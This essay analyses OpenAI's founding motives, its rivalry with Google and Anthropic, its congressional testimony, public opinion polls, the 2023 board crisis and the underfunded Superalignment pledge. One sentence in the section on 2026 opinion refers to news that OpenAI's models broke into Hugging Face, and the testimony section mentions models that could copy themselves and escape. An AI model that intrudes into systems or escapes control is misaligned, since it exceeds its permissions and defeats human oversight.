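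In these emails the founders wanted to beat Google rather than cooperate with it. Brockman hoped in 2015 that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards "humanity winning", but he also thought this was the best way to become a leading laboratory. No founder proposes an agreement with Google to slow down in the published emails, though they may have raised the idea by phone. Hedley suggested a coalition to OpenAI's executives.

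#### Altman's later vision

Altman has since criticized the desire to control AGI. In April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home, he wrote that AGI had a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". He meant the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI, according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

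Later that month, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that for everyone to benefit, "we need to build huge amounts of AI infrastructure". He attributed OpenAI's enormous purchases of compute to its belief in "universal prosperity". In 2015 he had given Musk a different reason to build AI first, to keep Google from doing so, though he already planned to use the technology for "individual empowerment". Both times, his plan required OpenAI to build the most powerful systems before sharing them. In 2026 he still argued for building quickly, but largely without citing the danger of a bad owner controlling AI.

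Hao's criticism of boomers and doomers applies to this hopeful version too. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of *Empire of AI*, she writes that both camps claimed "a moral authority to keep AI development within the control of its adherents". Putting AI in everyone's hands, as Altman wants to do, does not answer this criticism, because people who use a model through OpenAI's service have no say over what OpenAI builds next. He also concedes in the principles that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone.

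### The promise to stop competing

The Charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a project close to AGI and start helping it, but only if the project was "value-aligned" and safety-conscious. The Charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements". In March 2019, OpenAI went further in the draft announcement of its profit-making arm, saying it was willing to merge with such an organization even if investors got nothing.

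The promise addresses a real problem, because two careful laboratories racing each other may both cut corners, and if one drops out, the other has time to be careful. But OpenAI did not define "value-aligned", and it kept the right to decide who qualified. Its founders had started the company because they did not trust the leading laboratory, so the promise was unlikely to help the competitor that worried them most. It also gives no guidance when two laboratories are level, because each can say the other is not clearly ahead.

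Amodei's notes, as summarized by Tech Brew, suggest that the promise meant much less by the time Microsoft invested in 2019. Amodei had pushed for the clause and made it his main safety demand during the negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger. He now runs OpenAI's closest competitor, so he is not a neutral witness. But if his notes are accurate, OpenAI gave an investor with a billion dollars at stake the power to block a merger, months after telling the public that its mission came before its investors.

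OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It came closest to a merger in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the directors approached Amodei about combining the two companies, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", but the idea did not get far. The directors were looking for a chief executive, and nobody has shown that they were trying to keep the Charter's promise, although a merger would have ended a rivalry between two companies that both said they cared about safety.

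The clause was still useful to OpenAI. In February 2023, Altman cited it in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. A reader worried about a race could be reassured by OpenAI's promise to leave it. This is the kind of legitimation that matters to Hao's argument, although it does not show that the clause changed anyone's mind.

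Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out that Altman's 2026 principles do not include the Charter's promise. Altman expects only that there will be periods when OpenAI has to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could cover more competitors than the old clause, including ones OpenAI does not trust, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop for any of them. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the promise intact.

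### Anthropic and the launch of ChatGPT

Fear of catastrophe contributed directly to the founding of OpenAI's main rival. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020, and they announced Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021. By Hao's account, they disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilization. They also distrusted him personally, because they thought he had not been open about the Microsoft deal and told people what they wanted to hear. Someone who believed that AGI might kill everyone would see even a chief executive's ordinary evasions as a danger to humanity.

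The founders of Anthropic therefore made much the same decision that Altman had proposed in 2015, with OpenAI instead of Google as the rival. They knew the objection to it. Hao writes that people concerned with AI safety used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that competition would speed up AI development and leave less time to prepare. Many of the same people encouraged one another to work at the leading laboratories, hoping to influence what was built. Hao summarizes Amodei's own position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption.

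That distinction was hard to maintain. Hao reported that OpenAI's staff were preparing GPT-4 in autumn 2022 when they heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's executives did not want to come second, and within weeks the company released ChatGPT, based on an older model. Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, that year, but had held it back and used it for safety research. It later said it did not want to speed up progress in the field. Its restraint had little effect because OpenAI was responding to what it thought Anthropic might do.

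The 2015 reasoning does not explain this decision very well. Anthropic was a small company founded by people who feared AI more than Altman did, and its chatbot would not have given anyone control of the world. If OpenAI had been worried mainly about a careless competitor, Anthropic should have worried it less than almost any other company. Commercial rivalry, made worse by a personal quarrel, better explains the hurry.

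Google's reaction was also commercial. ChatGPT looked like a threat to its search engine, and by late December 2022 The New York Times had reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not released it widely, partly because executives worried that bad answers would hurt the company's reputation. Google already had the technology, but ChatGPT increased the commercial risk of waiting to release it.

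### What would have happened without OpenAI

ChatGPT's effect on Google is the best evidence that OpenAI sped up the race. It is less clear whether OpenAI also led its rivals to large language models, because they might have turned to them anyway.

DeepMind, the laboratory the founders feared, was best known for programs that learned to play games. It did not announce a language model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021. This timing fits Hao's view that OpenAI gave the field its obsession with scale. But OpenAI had not started with language either. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that the credible path to AGI was for AI agents to compete against one another in simulations, and he cited both OpenAI's Dota program and DeepMind's AlphaGo as proof. The two laboratories were then taking roughly the same approach. OpenAI changed its approach when its language models did well, which the founders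 could not have predicted from their fear of Google.

Google also had most of what it needed. By OpenAI's 2017 estimate, Google Brain had more than 160 times as many GPUs as OpenAI, and DeepMind had rented 5,000 for AlphaGo alone. Google had recently used about a hundred times the usual compute to design a single image classifier, so someone there was already willing to run very large experiments. Its researchers invented the transformer in 2017 and released BERT, a language model larger than GPT-1, in October 2018. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, Hao says Google already had a monopoly on much of the top talent when Altman was planning OpenAI. Without OpenAI, some of its best researchers would probably have stayed at Google or gone there.

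These advantages did not guarantee that Google would build something like GPT-3. Many teams with different ideas shared its hardware, and Sutskever had heard that Brain's experiments used up DeepMind's share. OpenAI could put most of its resources into one model. In December 2018 Musk put OpenAI's chance of mattering at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically and found billions of dollars a year. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 seven weeks later, five months before Microsoft's investment, so a small laboratory committed to one approach could evidently do something a much richer one had not yet chosen to do.

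Other companies were close behind, however. Google described a language model with 11 billion parameters in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion the following February. Both were far larger than GPT-2 and came out before GPT-3. By early 2020, then, several companies had the skill and money to keep building larger models. Some of this work may have been a response to GPT-2, though, so it cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed.

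#### A rough estimate of the delay

Falling costs would have made the same step easier each year. If the 2.5-fold annual fall that Karpathy calculated for GPT-2 applied to larger models, a cautious company willing to spend only a tenth as much as OpenAI could have trained an equivalent model after

ln 10 / ln 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years

and one willing to spend a hundredth as much could have done it after about five. These figures assume that costs would have fallen just as quickly without the race. They probably would not have, because some of the savings came from engineers and chip makers responding to demand for large models. The estimate also leaves out the time a company might take to decide that a chatbot was worth releasing. Google had LaMDA for more than a year and a half before ChatGPT and could have waited longer.

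OpenAI therefore probably brought the public race forward by some years, though most of the evidence for this comes from ChatGPT. There is much less reason to think that the field would have taken a different direction without OpenAI, because researchers at several companies had seen that larger models worked, and the hardware to build them was getting cheaper. Safety advocates believe that alignment needs more time, so for them losing even two years would be serious. It would matter less to Hao, who wanted a different kind of AI rather than the same kind later.

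Fear of catastrophe was only partly to blame for what happened in those years. It helped lead to OpenAI's founding, but the company turned to large language models because of experimental results, and it hurried the launch that alarmed Google because of rivalry. Anthropic is the clearest case of fear adding a competitor, because its founders left senior jobs at a leading laboratory largely over how it was handling the danger. According to Desmarais, Anthropic was valued at $800 billion by April 2026, about the same as OpenAI.

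## Whom the warnings persuaded

OpenAI's founders wrote their launch announcement with particular readers in mind. On 22 November 2015, nearly three weeks before the launch, Brockman sent Musk a draft and said its message mainly had to appeal to "the research community (or at least the subset we want to hire)". Musk also wanted a version for everyone else, because he saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". Both emails are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They are not evidence of bad faith, since most organizations choose their words this carefully when they launch. They also don't show which words worked or whom they persuaded.

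### Researchers

Musk told Altman that the announcement was meant to attract top talent, yet neither man mentioned danger in the opening paragraphs they drafted. Musk wrote of spreading AI "in the spirit of liberty" as an extension of individual human wills, and Altman wrote that it should not "be concentrated in the hands of the few". The published announcement included a sentence about the damage human-level AI could do, but the founders first expected to attract researchers with a chance to do good outside a big company.

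The appeal seems to have worked on the first recruits. On launch day, with DeepMind preparing its counteroffers, Altman told Musk that everyone felt great and quoted recruits as joking that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk was OpenAI's biggest donor and would have liked to hear this. Altman thought the mission motivated all the recruits, but he did not want to rely on it. An hour earlier, he had asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

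The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each member to promise to ignore counteroffers. Members also received a stake in Y Combinator's startups. Some gave up little pay to join, such as John Schulman, who had an offer of $250,000 from DeepMind and thought he could easily get $300,000. Others gave up far more. Google paid Ian Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year, which was $490,000 more than OpenAI's salary, before counting the startup shares. He joined anyway, but by January 2018 Brockman was listing him as a Google researcher again.

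People who accept a pay cut that large want something besides money, but it could be freedom, good colleagues or the nonprofit's ideals. None of these recruits cites fear of extinction in the published emails. The danger is more likely to have attracted Amodei, who was worried about superintelligence before OpenAI existed. He later left, largely because of how the company was handling that danger. Employees who join for moral reasons can also raise moral objections to the company's plans. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering raising money through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it, and that it was really important to get the staff's agreement. OpenAI dropped the idea within weeks, though Musk also opposed it because he feared a loss of credibility.

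#### "Our biggest tool"

Ten days after Altman's email about the safety team, on 31 January, Musk told the founders that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google and threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing. Brockman's reply that night included a section headed "Moral high ground", which began, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI had to do four things:

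- try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty should be to humanity
- put more effort into safety and control, "rather than the fig leaf you've noted in other institutions"
- give governments unbiased policy advice, since they mistrusted what companies told them
- be seen as an organization that provides a public good to researchers and keeps others honest.

Of the published emails, this one comes closest to proving the charge of salesmanship. In it, a founder described OpenAI's ethical reputation as a tool, as part of a plan to raise money and grow to 900 people. He also paid attention to appearances, writing that OpenAI had to "communicate" its unwillingness to win a race at any cost and to "be perceived" as a public good.

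But Brockman argued for real work on safety, because it didn't matter who won if everyone died. Someone who wanted only the reputation could have settled for a fig leaf. He may have made the argument to please Musk, who had complained about other institutions' fig leaves, but the more natural reading is that he believed in the cause and knew it was useful. That reading supports the legitimation claim more than it supports the charge of deceit. The reputation he wanted to protect also depended on much more than warnings. OpenAI could have claimed the moral high ground by being a nonprofit that shared its research, even if nobody there had feared extinction.

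In the same email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp". Recruits apparently liked the mission, but some still took better-paid offers. A little over a year later, OpenAI set up its profit-making arm, which could give employees a financial stake in the company.

### Donors and investors

Musk gave to OpenAI partly because he was afraid of AI. In November 2015 he told Altman that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". According to Field, Musk was explaining why he would give OpenAI his time even if that left less for SpaceX and Tesla. He also used the mission to win over others. The following April he asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, whether OpenAI could buy an early unit of a new supercomputer, and stressed that OpenAI was a nonprofit trying to develop safe AGI.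 Huang promised it one of the first, though he may have been as interested in Musk as in the mission.

Musk withheld money from OpenAI even though he remained afraid of what Google might do. In August 2017, during the argument over control, his financial adviser held back the usual quarterly gift of $5 million, and Musk told him to keep holding it. By November 2018 Musk no longer thought giving money to OpenAI was a good way to stop Google, because he had lost confidence that OpenAI could raise enough to be a counterweight. He was trying to build one at Tesla instead.

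Another donor seems to have cared about the moral high ground. Holden Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, the foundation whose largest grant had gone to OpenAI. In September 2017 Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give substantially more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million. Musk heard this third-hand, and Karnofsky had made no firm commitment, but it suggests that people worried about catastrophe would fund an organization whose structure they trusted.

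Brockman wrote in his memo that he and Sutskever could convince other wealthy, "reputable people" that AGI might really arrive within ten years. He found that they had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". If fear of AGI had been their main motive, they would have had no obvious reason to prefer investing, since a donation can pay for safety just as well. Their preference suggests that many saw AGI as an opportunity, though some may have wanted both a return and a say in how AGI turned out.

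Two months later, Zilis told Musk that Altman was designing an investment for four or five large corporations, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. The corporations seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons", meaning that they wanted access to the technology.

In the term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, OpenAI warned investors in a large purple box that they might lose everything, and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it might be hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. These warnings were sensible for a company with no duty to make a profit, but they also implied that OpenAI might build something powerful enough to make money obsolete. This fits Serazio's argument that a warning can advertise power, although the danger described here is to investors' money rather than to humanity.

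#### The Microsoft email

On 12 June 2019, about six weeks before Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, explained his reasons for investing in a private email to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became a court exhibit. Confino (2024) described it as the start of Microsoft's spending on AI.

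Scott now said he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing over "game-playing" stunts. He became "very, very worried" when he saw that Google had used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Google had published the design of BERT-large, its model with 340 million parameters, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train its own version. Google had had the model for at least six months before Microsoft started. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". Scott concluded that Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

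Nadella replied that Scott's email explained "why I want us to do this" and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Both men feared Google rather than an AI catastrophe. Most of the email is redacted, so Scott may have discussed safety in a part the public cannot see. The visible parts make a complete business case that doesn't rely on safety, and OpenAI impressed him with "the scale of their ambition".

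This evidence suggests that donors and investors had different motives. Fear of catastrophe helped raise roughly $135 million in donations from Musk and others. The promise of a powerful technology, and the fear of missing out on it, brought in the first billion dollars from Microsoft and probably most of the investment that followed. But the donations came first, and without them OpenAI might never have built GPT-2 or assembled a team worth investing in. The warnings may therefore have mattered more than their share of the money suggests.

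### Lawmakers

Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, praised him for drawing attention to AI's "pitfalls as well as the promise" and said this was why the senators wanted him there. According to Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, Altman then suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should be able to take a licence away, and Altman said it clearly should.

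Altman's candour about the dangers helped him win a respectful hearing, but he mostly discussed dangers other than extinction. Asked for his worst fear, he said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" and mostly avoided specifics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*. He came closest to discussing loss of control when he proposed blocking models that could copy themselves and escape. Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare" was the loss of jobs. Several senators also attributed their interest to regret that Congress had failed to regulate social media, which they would have felt whatever Altman said.

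Later that month Altman signed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was a much starker warning than his testimony, but it included no proposal for a particular law. The testimony is the better test of whether he would accept limits, because in it he named a rule that might have applied to his own company.

#### Whether the rules would have shut out rivals

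Many people suspected a commercial motive. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* called the request "a smart maneuver", because a company that expects regulation can help shape it by seeming to welcome it. The more serious charge is that licences would have protected OpenAI from smaller competitors.

Suppose getting a licence costs $20 million. That is 2% of a developer's budget if it spends $1 billion, but 40% if it spends $50 million. Altman's threshold would have spared the small developer at first, because only the most capable models would have needed a licence. As training became cheaper, though, smaller companies would have reached the threshold with much less money for lawyers and tests. Developers who publish their weights would have had a further problem, because a regulator cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

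The proposal would also have affected OpenAI first, because it had the most capable model. A licence that an agency could revoke would have let the government close OpenAI's main business. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a much bigger and older company, told the senators that she did not think they needed a new agency and wanted them to regulate particular uses of AI instead. IBM's opposition is some evidence against the view that licensing was simply a gift to large companies, though IBM was not a leader in building large models and may have expected different rules to suit it better.

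The charge of capture also requires a law that protected OpenAI from competitors, and Congress did not create the agency. Altman may have gained goodwill from his offer, but he got no such protection.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is more damaging. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported from documents that the company had worked to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reported that OpenAI successfully argued that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as "high risk", a category with strict legal requirements. OpenAI replied that it had commented on a draft in September 2022 at the request of EU policymakers, and that it supported the law's goal.

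OpenAI's resistance in Brussels came eight months before Altman's testimony, so it was not breaking a promise to accept licences. The two positions can be consistent if one believes that GPT-3 was fairly safe and that much more capable models would not be. But they were also convenient for OpenAI, which resisted a rule that was about to cover its existing products and supported an unwritten one for models that mostly did not exist yet.

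#### The 2025 testimony

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, he used his spoken opening to talk about ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, the huge training facility OpenAI was building in Abilene, Texas, and his childhood as "a computer nerd" in St. Louis. He did not mention the danger of AI. Lima-Strong (2025), *Transcript*, describes a notable shift from his position two years earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

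Altman's most quoted answer was narrower than some accounts suggest. A senator asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a heavy-handed European process of prior government approval, and Altman said he thought it would be "disastrous", according to a machine transcript on Coconote. He was not rejecting every kind of safety testing. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said, "No, I think some policy is good" (Tech Brew, 2025). But in 2023 he had proposed requiring a licence to develop and release a model, which is a form of prior approval.

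Altman was also less enthusiastic about standards than the other executives at the hearing. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the industry needed NIST, the government's standards institute, to help develop standards. The heads of AMD and CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft all said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The exchange is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

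By the second hearing, Donald Trump was president again, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired it, complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported paternalistic rules. Altman may have changed his mind after two years in which GPT-4 caused no disaster, or he may have been telling each group of senators what it wanted to hear. Either way, the 2025 hearing counts against the claim that OpenAI needed talk of catastrophe to win political support. Fear of a foreign rival and hope for economic growth were enough for Cruz to praise the company's $500 billion infrastructure project, by far its most expensive attempt at scaling, as part of a race against China.

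### The public

Bender and Hanna argue that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 10,800 participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

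One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big an impact those outcomes would have.

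The table gives the change in ratings among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group. The p-values show how easily chance could produce a difference at least as large, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
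|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |

The stories made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point on the five-point scale. Only one result, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, looks like distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. The unadjusted p-value in the third experiment implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as 0.42. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more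 likely than existential ones, whichever stories they had read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which a frightening article makes a reader care less about biased software or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered questions immediately. It also didn't test senators, whose forum was the subject of part of Bender and Hanna's argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments leave open how such stories affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A senator can hold only a limited number of hearings, and so can neglect one danger to focus on another without caring any less about the first.

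#### Opinion in late 2026

By autumn 2026 many Americans shared the fear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. Most of the public now seems to accept the danger but not the companies' right to manage it, while Hao's argument depends on people accepting both.

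People also want remedies that would constrain the companies. In the same poll, 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Asked about pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a late-September survey of 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, the argument that had worked with Cruz (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

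It is hard to say how much of this the companies' warnings caused. Both polls came soon after Coxon's resignation and the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an intrusion may frighten people more than a prediction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Both groups had heard three years of warnings. If the warnings alone had changed minds, concern should have risen in both, so political loyalties probably affected how people responded. Quinnipiac also found that more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

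#### The data-center votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centers.

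Reporters did not give fear of extinction as a main reason for the results. Trapnell lists water and electricity demand, noise, and land use. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports anger over utility costs and pollution, and connects the votes to a years-long campaign by Black environmental organizers. Distrust of AI may make someone quicker to object to a noisy building, but these results cannot separate the two motives.

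The places that voted were also not typical, since a measure usually reaches the ballot where people already object to a project. But opposition extended beyond them. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centers. Altman says that everyone will benefit from huge amounts of AI infrastructure, but most people who had the chance to vote on having it nearby wanted to limit it or keep it out.

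## What OpenAI did when safety had a cost

OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models twice in 2026, and its defenders can cite the pauses as evidence that it will give up speed for safety. But in several conflicts between 2019 and 2024, people responsible for safety at OpenAI thought the company had put money or speed first.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because it requires a sacrifice an insincere person would not make. The economist Michael Spence used the idea in 1973 to explain why employers might pay graduates more even if their courses taught them nothing useful. If able students find a degree easier to finish, finishing it is evidence of ability. A company sacrifices little by talking about extinction, so such talk is weak evidence of what it will do when a precaution would set it back a month against a competitor.

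Some costs are better evidence than others. Suppose a precaution costs a company c. The company expects to gain B in reputation by taking it, and to lose P if it refuses, perhaps through a lawsuit, a new law or a repeat of the same accident. Let s be the value it places on safety for its own sake. It will take the precaution if

c < B + P + s

A precaution is evidence that a company sincerely values safety only if it costs more than the combined value of the goodwill it earns and the trouble it avoids. Otherwise, an insincere company would take it too. Suppose a pause costs $300 million, and the company expects $200 million of goodwill and $200 million of avoided trouble. Any company would pause. If goodwill and avoided trouble total only $100 million, a company that pauses must value safety itself at more than $200 million.

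A cost c is forced if it is less than P, the cost of refusing. It is reputational if it exceeds P but the goodwill gained, B, makes up the difference. It is freely chosen if it exceeds P and B combined. Outsiders have to guess B and P, so they can reasonably disagree about how to classify a particular cost.

Kokotajlo risked his shares to stay free to criticize OpenAI, which is evidence about him rather than about OpenAI. When a group of worried employees resigns, that suggests they were sincere but also that they had lost an argument. Evidence about the organization comes from who wins such arguments and how it behaves after the losers leave.

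### Microsoft's terms in 2019

OpenAI promised in its Charter to put humanity first, and in March 2019 it told future investors that the mission came before their returns. Microsoft invested that July. In *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that Dario Amodei and other safety staff were alarmed to learn that Altman had promised Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than they had understood from him. They feared that if a model proved unsafe, these commitments would make it very hard to prevent its deployment.

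Microsoft's veto over mergers made it harder for OpenAI to leave the AI race, and the access terms could weaken OpenAI's control over what it had already built.

OpenAI later explained that Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. An investor would presumably have paid more for a licence without that exception, so OpenAI probably gave up some money to keep it. But the exception would not have helped with a dangerous model short of AGI, which was what the safety staff were worried about.

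Altman could have made this deal sincerely. If he thought a careful laboratory had to lead and could not lead without Microsoft's computers, refusing the money would also have looked dangerous. The deal is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to stop competing, which was meaningful only if OpenAI could keep it without an investor's permission. Amodei's faction lost the argument, and many of its members left to found Anthropic.

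### The dismissal of Altman in 2023

OpenAI's other main safeguard was a nonprofit board that could remove the chief executive. Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. Five months later the directors fired him because, they said, he had not been consistently candid with them.

Sutskever, a director as well as chief scientist, had prepared the case against Altman. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* describes about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever compiled for the board. One of his memos starts with a list of things Altman allegedly did consistently, beginning with "Lying", according to Tech Brew.

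The board's statement did not mention danger, but some of the people behind the dismissal were clearly thinking about AGI. Fortune (2025), citing Hao's reporting, quotes Sutskever saying he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told staff that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), some directors read the memos as proof that a man entrusted with "the future of humanity" could not be trusted. For people who believed that, Altman's lack of candour was also a safety problem.

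OpenAI has disputed this reading. In March 2024 it announced the findings of a law firm its new board had hired to review the dismissal. The firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but concluded that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Outsiders cannot check how it reached that conclusion because, as Tech Brew notes, the investigation produced no written report. The two accounts may also concern different things, since a director can distrust a chief executive's fitness to build AGI without objecting to any current product.

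The board's dismissal of Altman lasted a few days. Hundreds of employees and managers threatened to quit unless he returned, and Goldman (2024) described the organization as "marching in lockstep". Microsoft offered them jobs. Sutskever signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

The staff did not necessarily reject safety. The directors had asked them to accept the removal of their chief executive and had given almost no examples of what he had done wrong. Employees also had a lot of money at stake, since many were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But the episode showed that the board could not use its power over Altman without the support of people who would lose money if it did. That power was meant to protect safety when it conflicted with profit, and it failed its first serious test, whether or not safety was the main issue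 in the dispute.

Altman wrote in April 2026 that he was "not proud of handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend*. Tech Brew reports that by then his allies filled the board that was supposed to supervise him.

### The fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how people could control machines much smarter than themselves. OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and pledged a fifth of its compute to the work. A researcher who feared extinction would have had a strong reason to join or stay.

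The team received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to the New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarizes.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded. OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, over four years, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more computers. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The promise also did not specify how much the team would get at any given time. On the least generous reading, OpenAI could have spread the 20% evenly over the four years, giving the team 5% of the 2023 total in the first year. With the same doubling, that would be 2.5% of the total at the end of that year, not far above what the team reportedly got.

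OpenAI might therefore have come close to keeping its promise as worded while giving the team far less than most readers would have expected. That reading is open to dispute, and Leike, the team's leader, evidently did not accept it. He resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever, and wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups.

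Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so his resignation may not have cost him much money. His complaint is still good evidence because he had led the team and knew what it had received.

The Superalignment pledge is a better test of OpenAI's priorities than the Microsoft deal. OpenAI had already gained most of the goodwill by announcing the pledge, no law required it to deliver, and few outsiders could tell whether it had. It had little reason besides concern for safety to provide the promised compute, and by most accounts it kept nearly all of it for other work. OpenAI's staff badly needed compute for products and new models at the time, which explains the decision but also shows that the company put that work ahead of the pledge.

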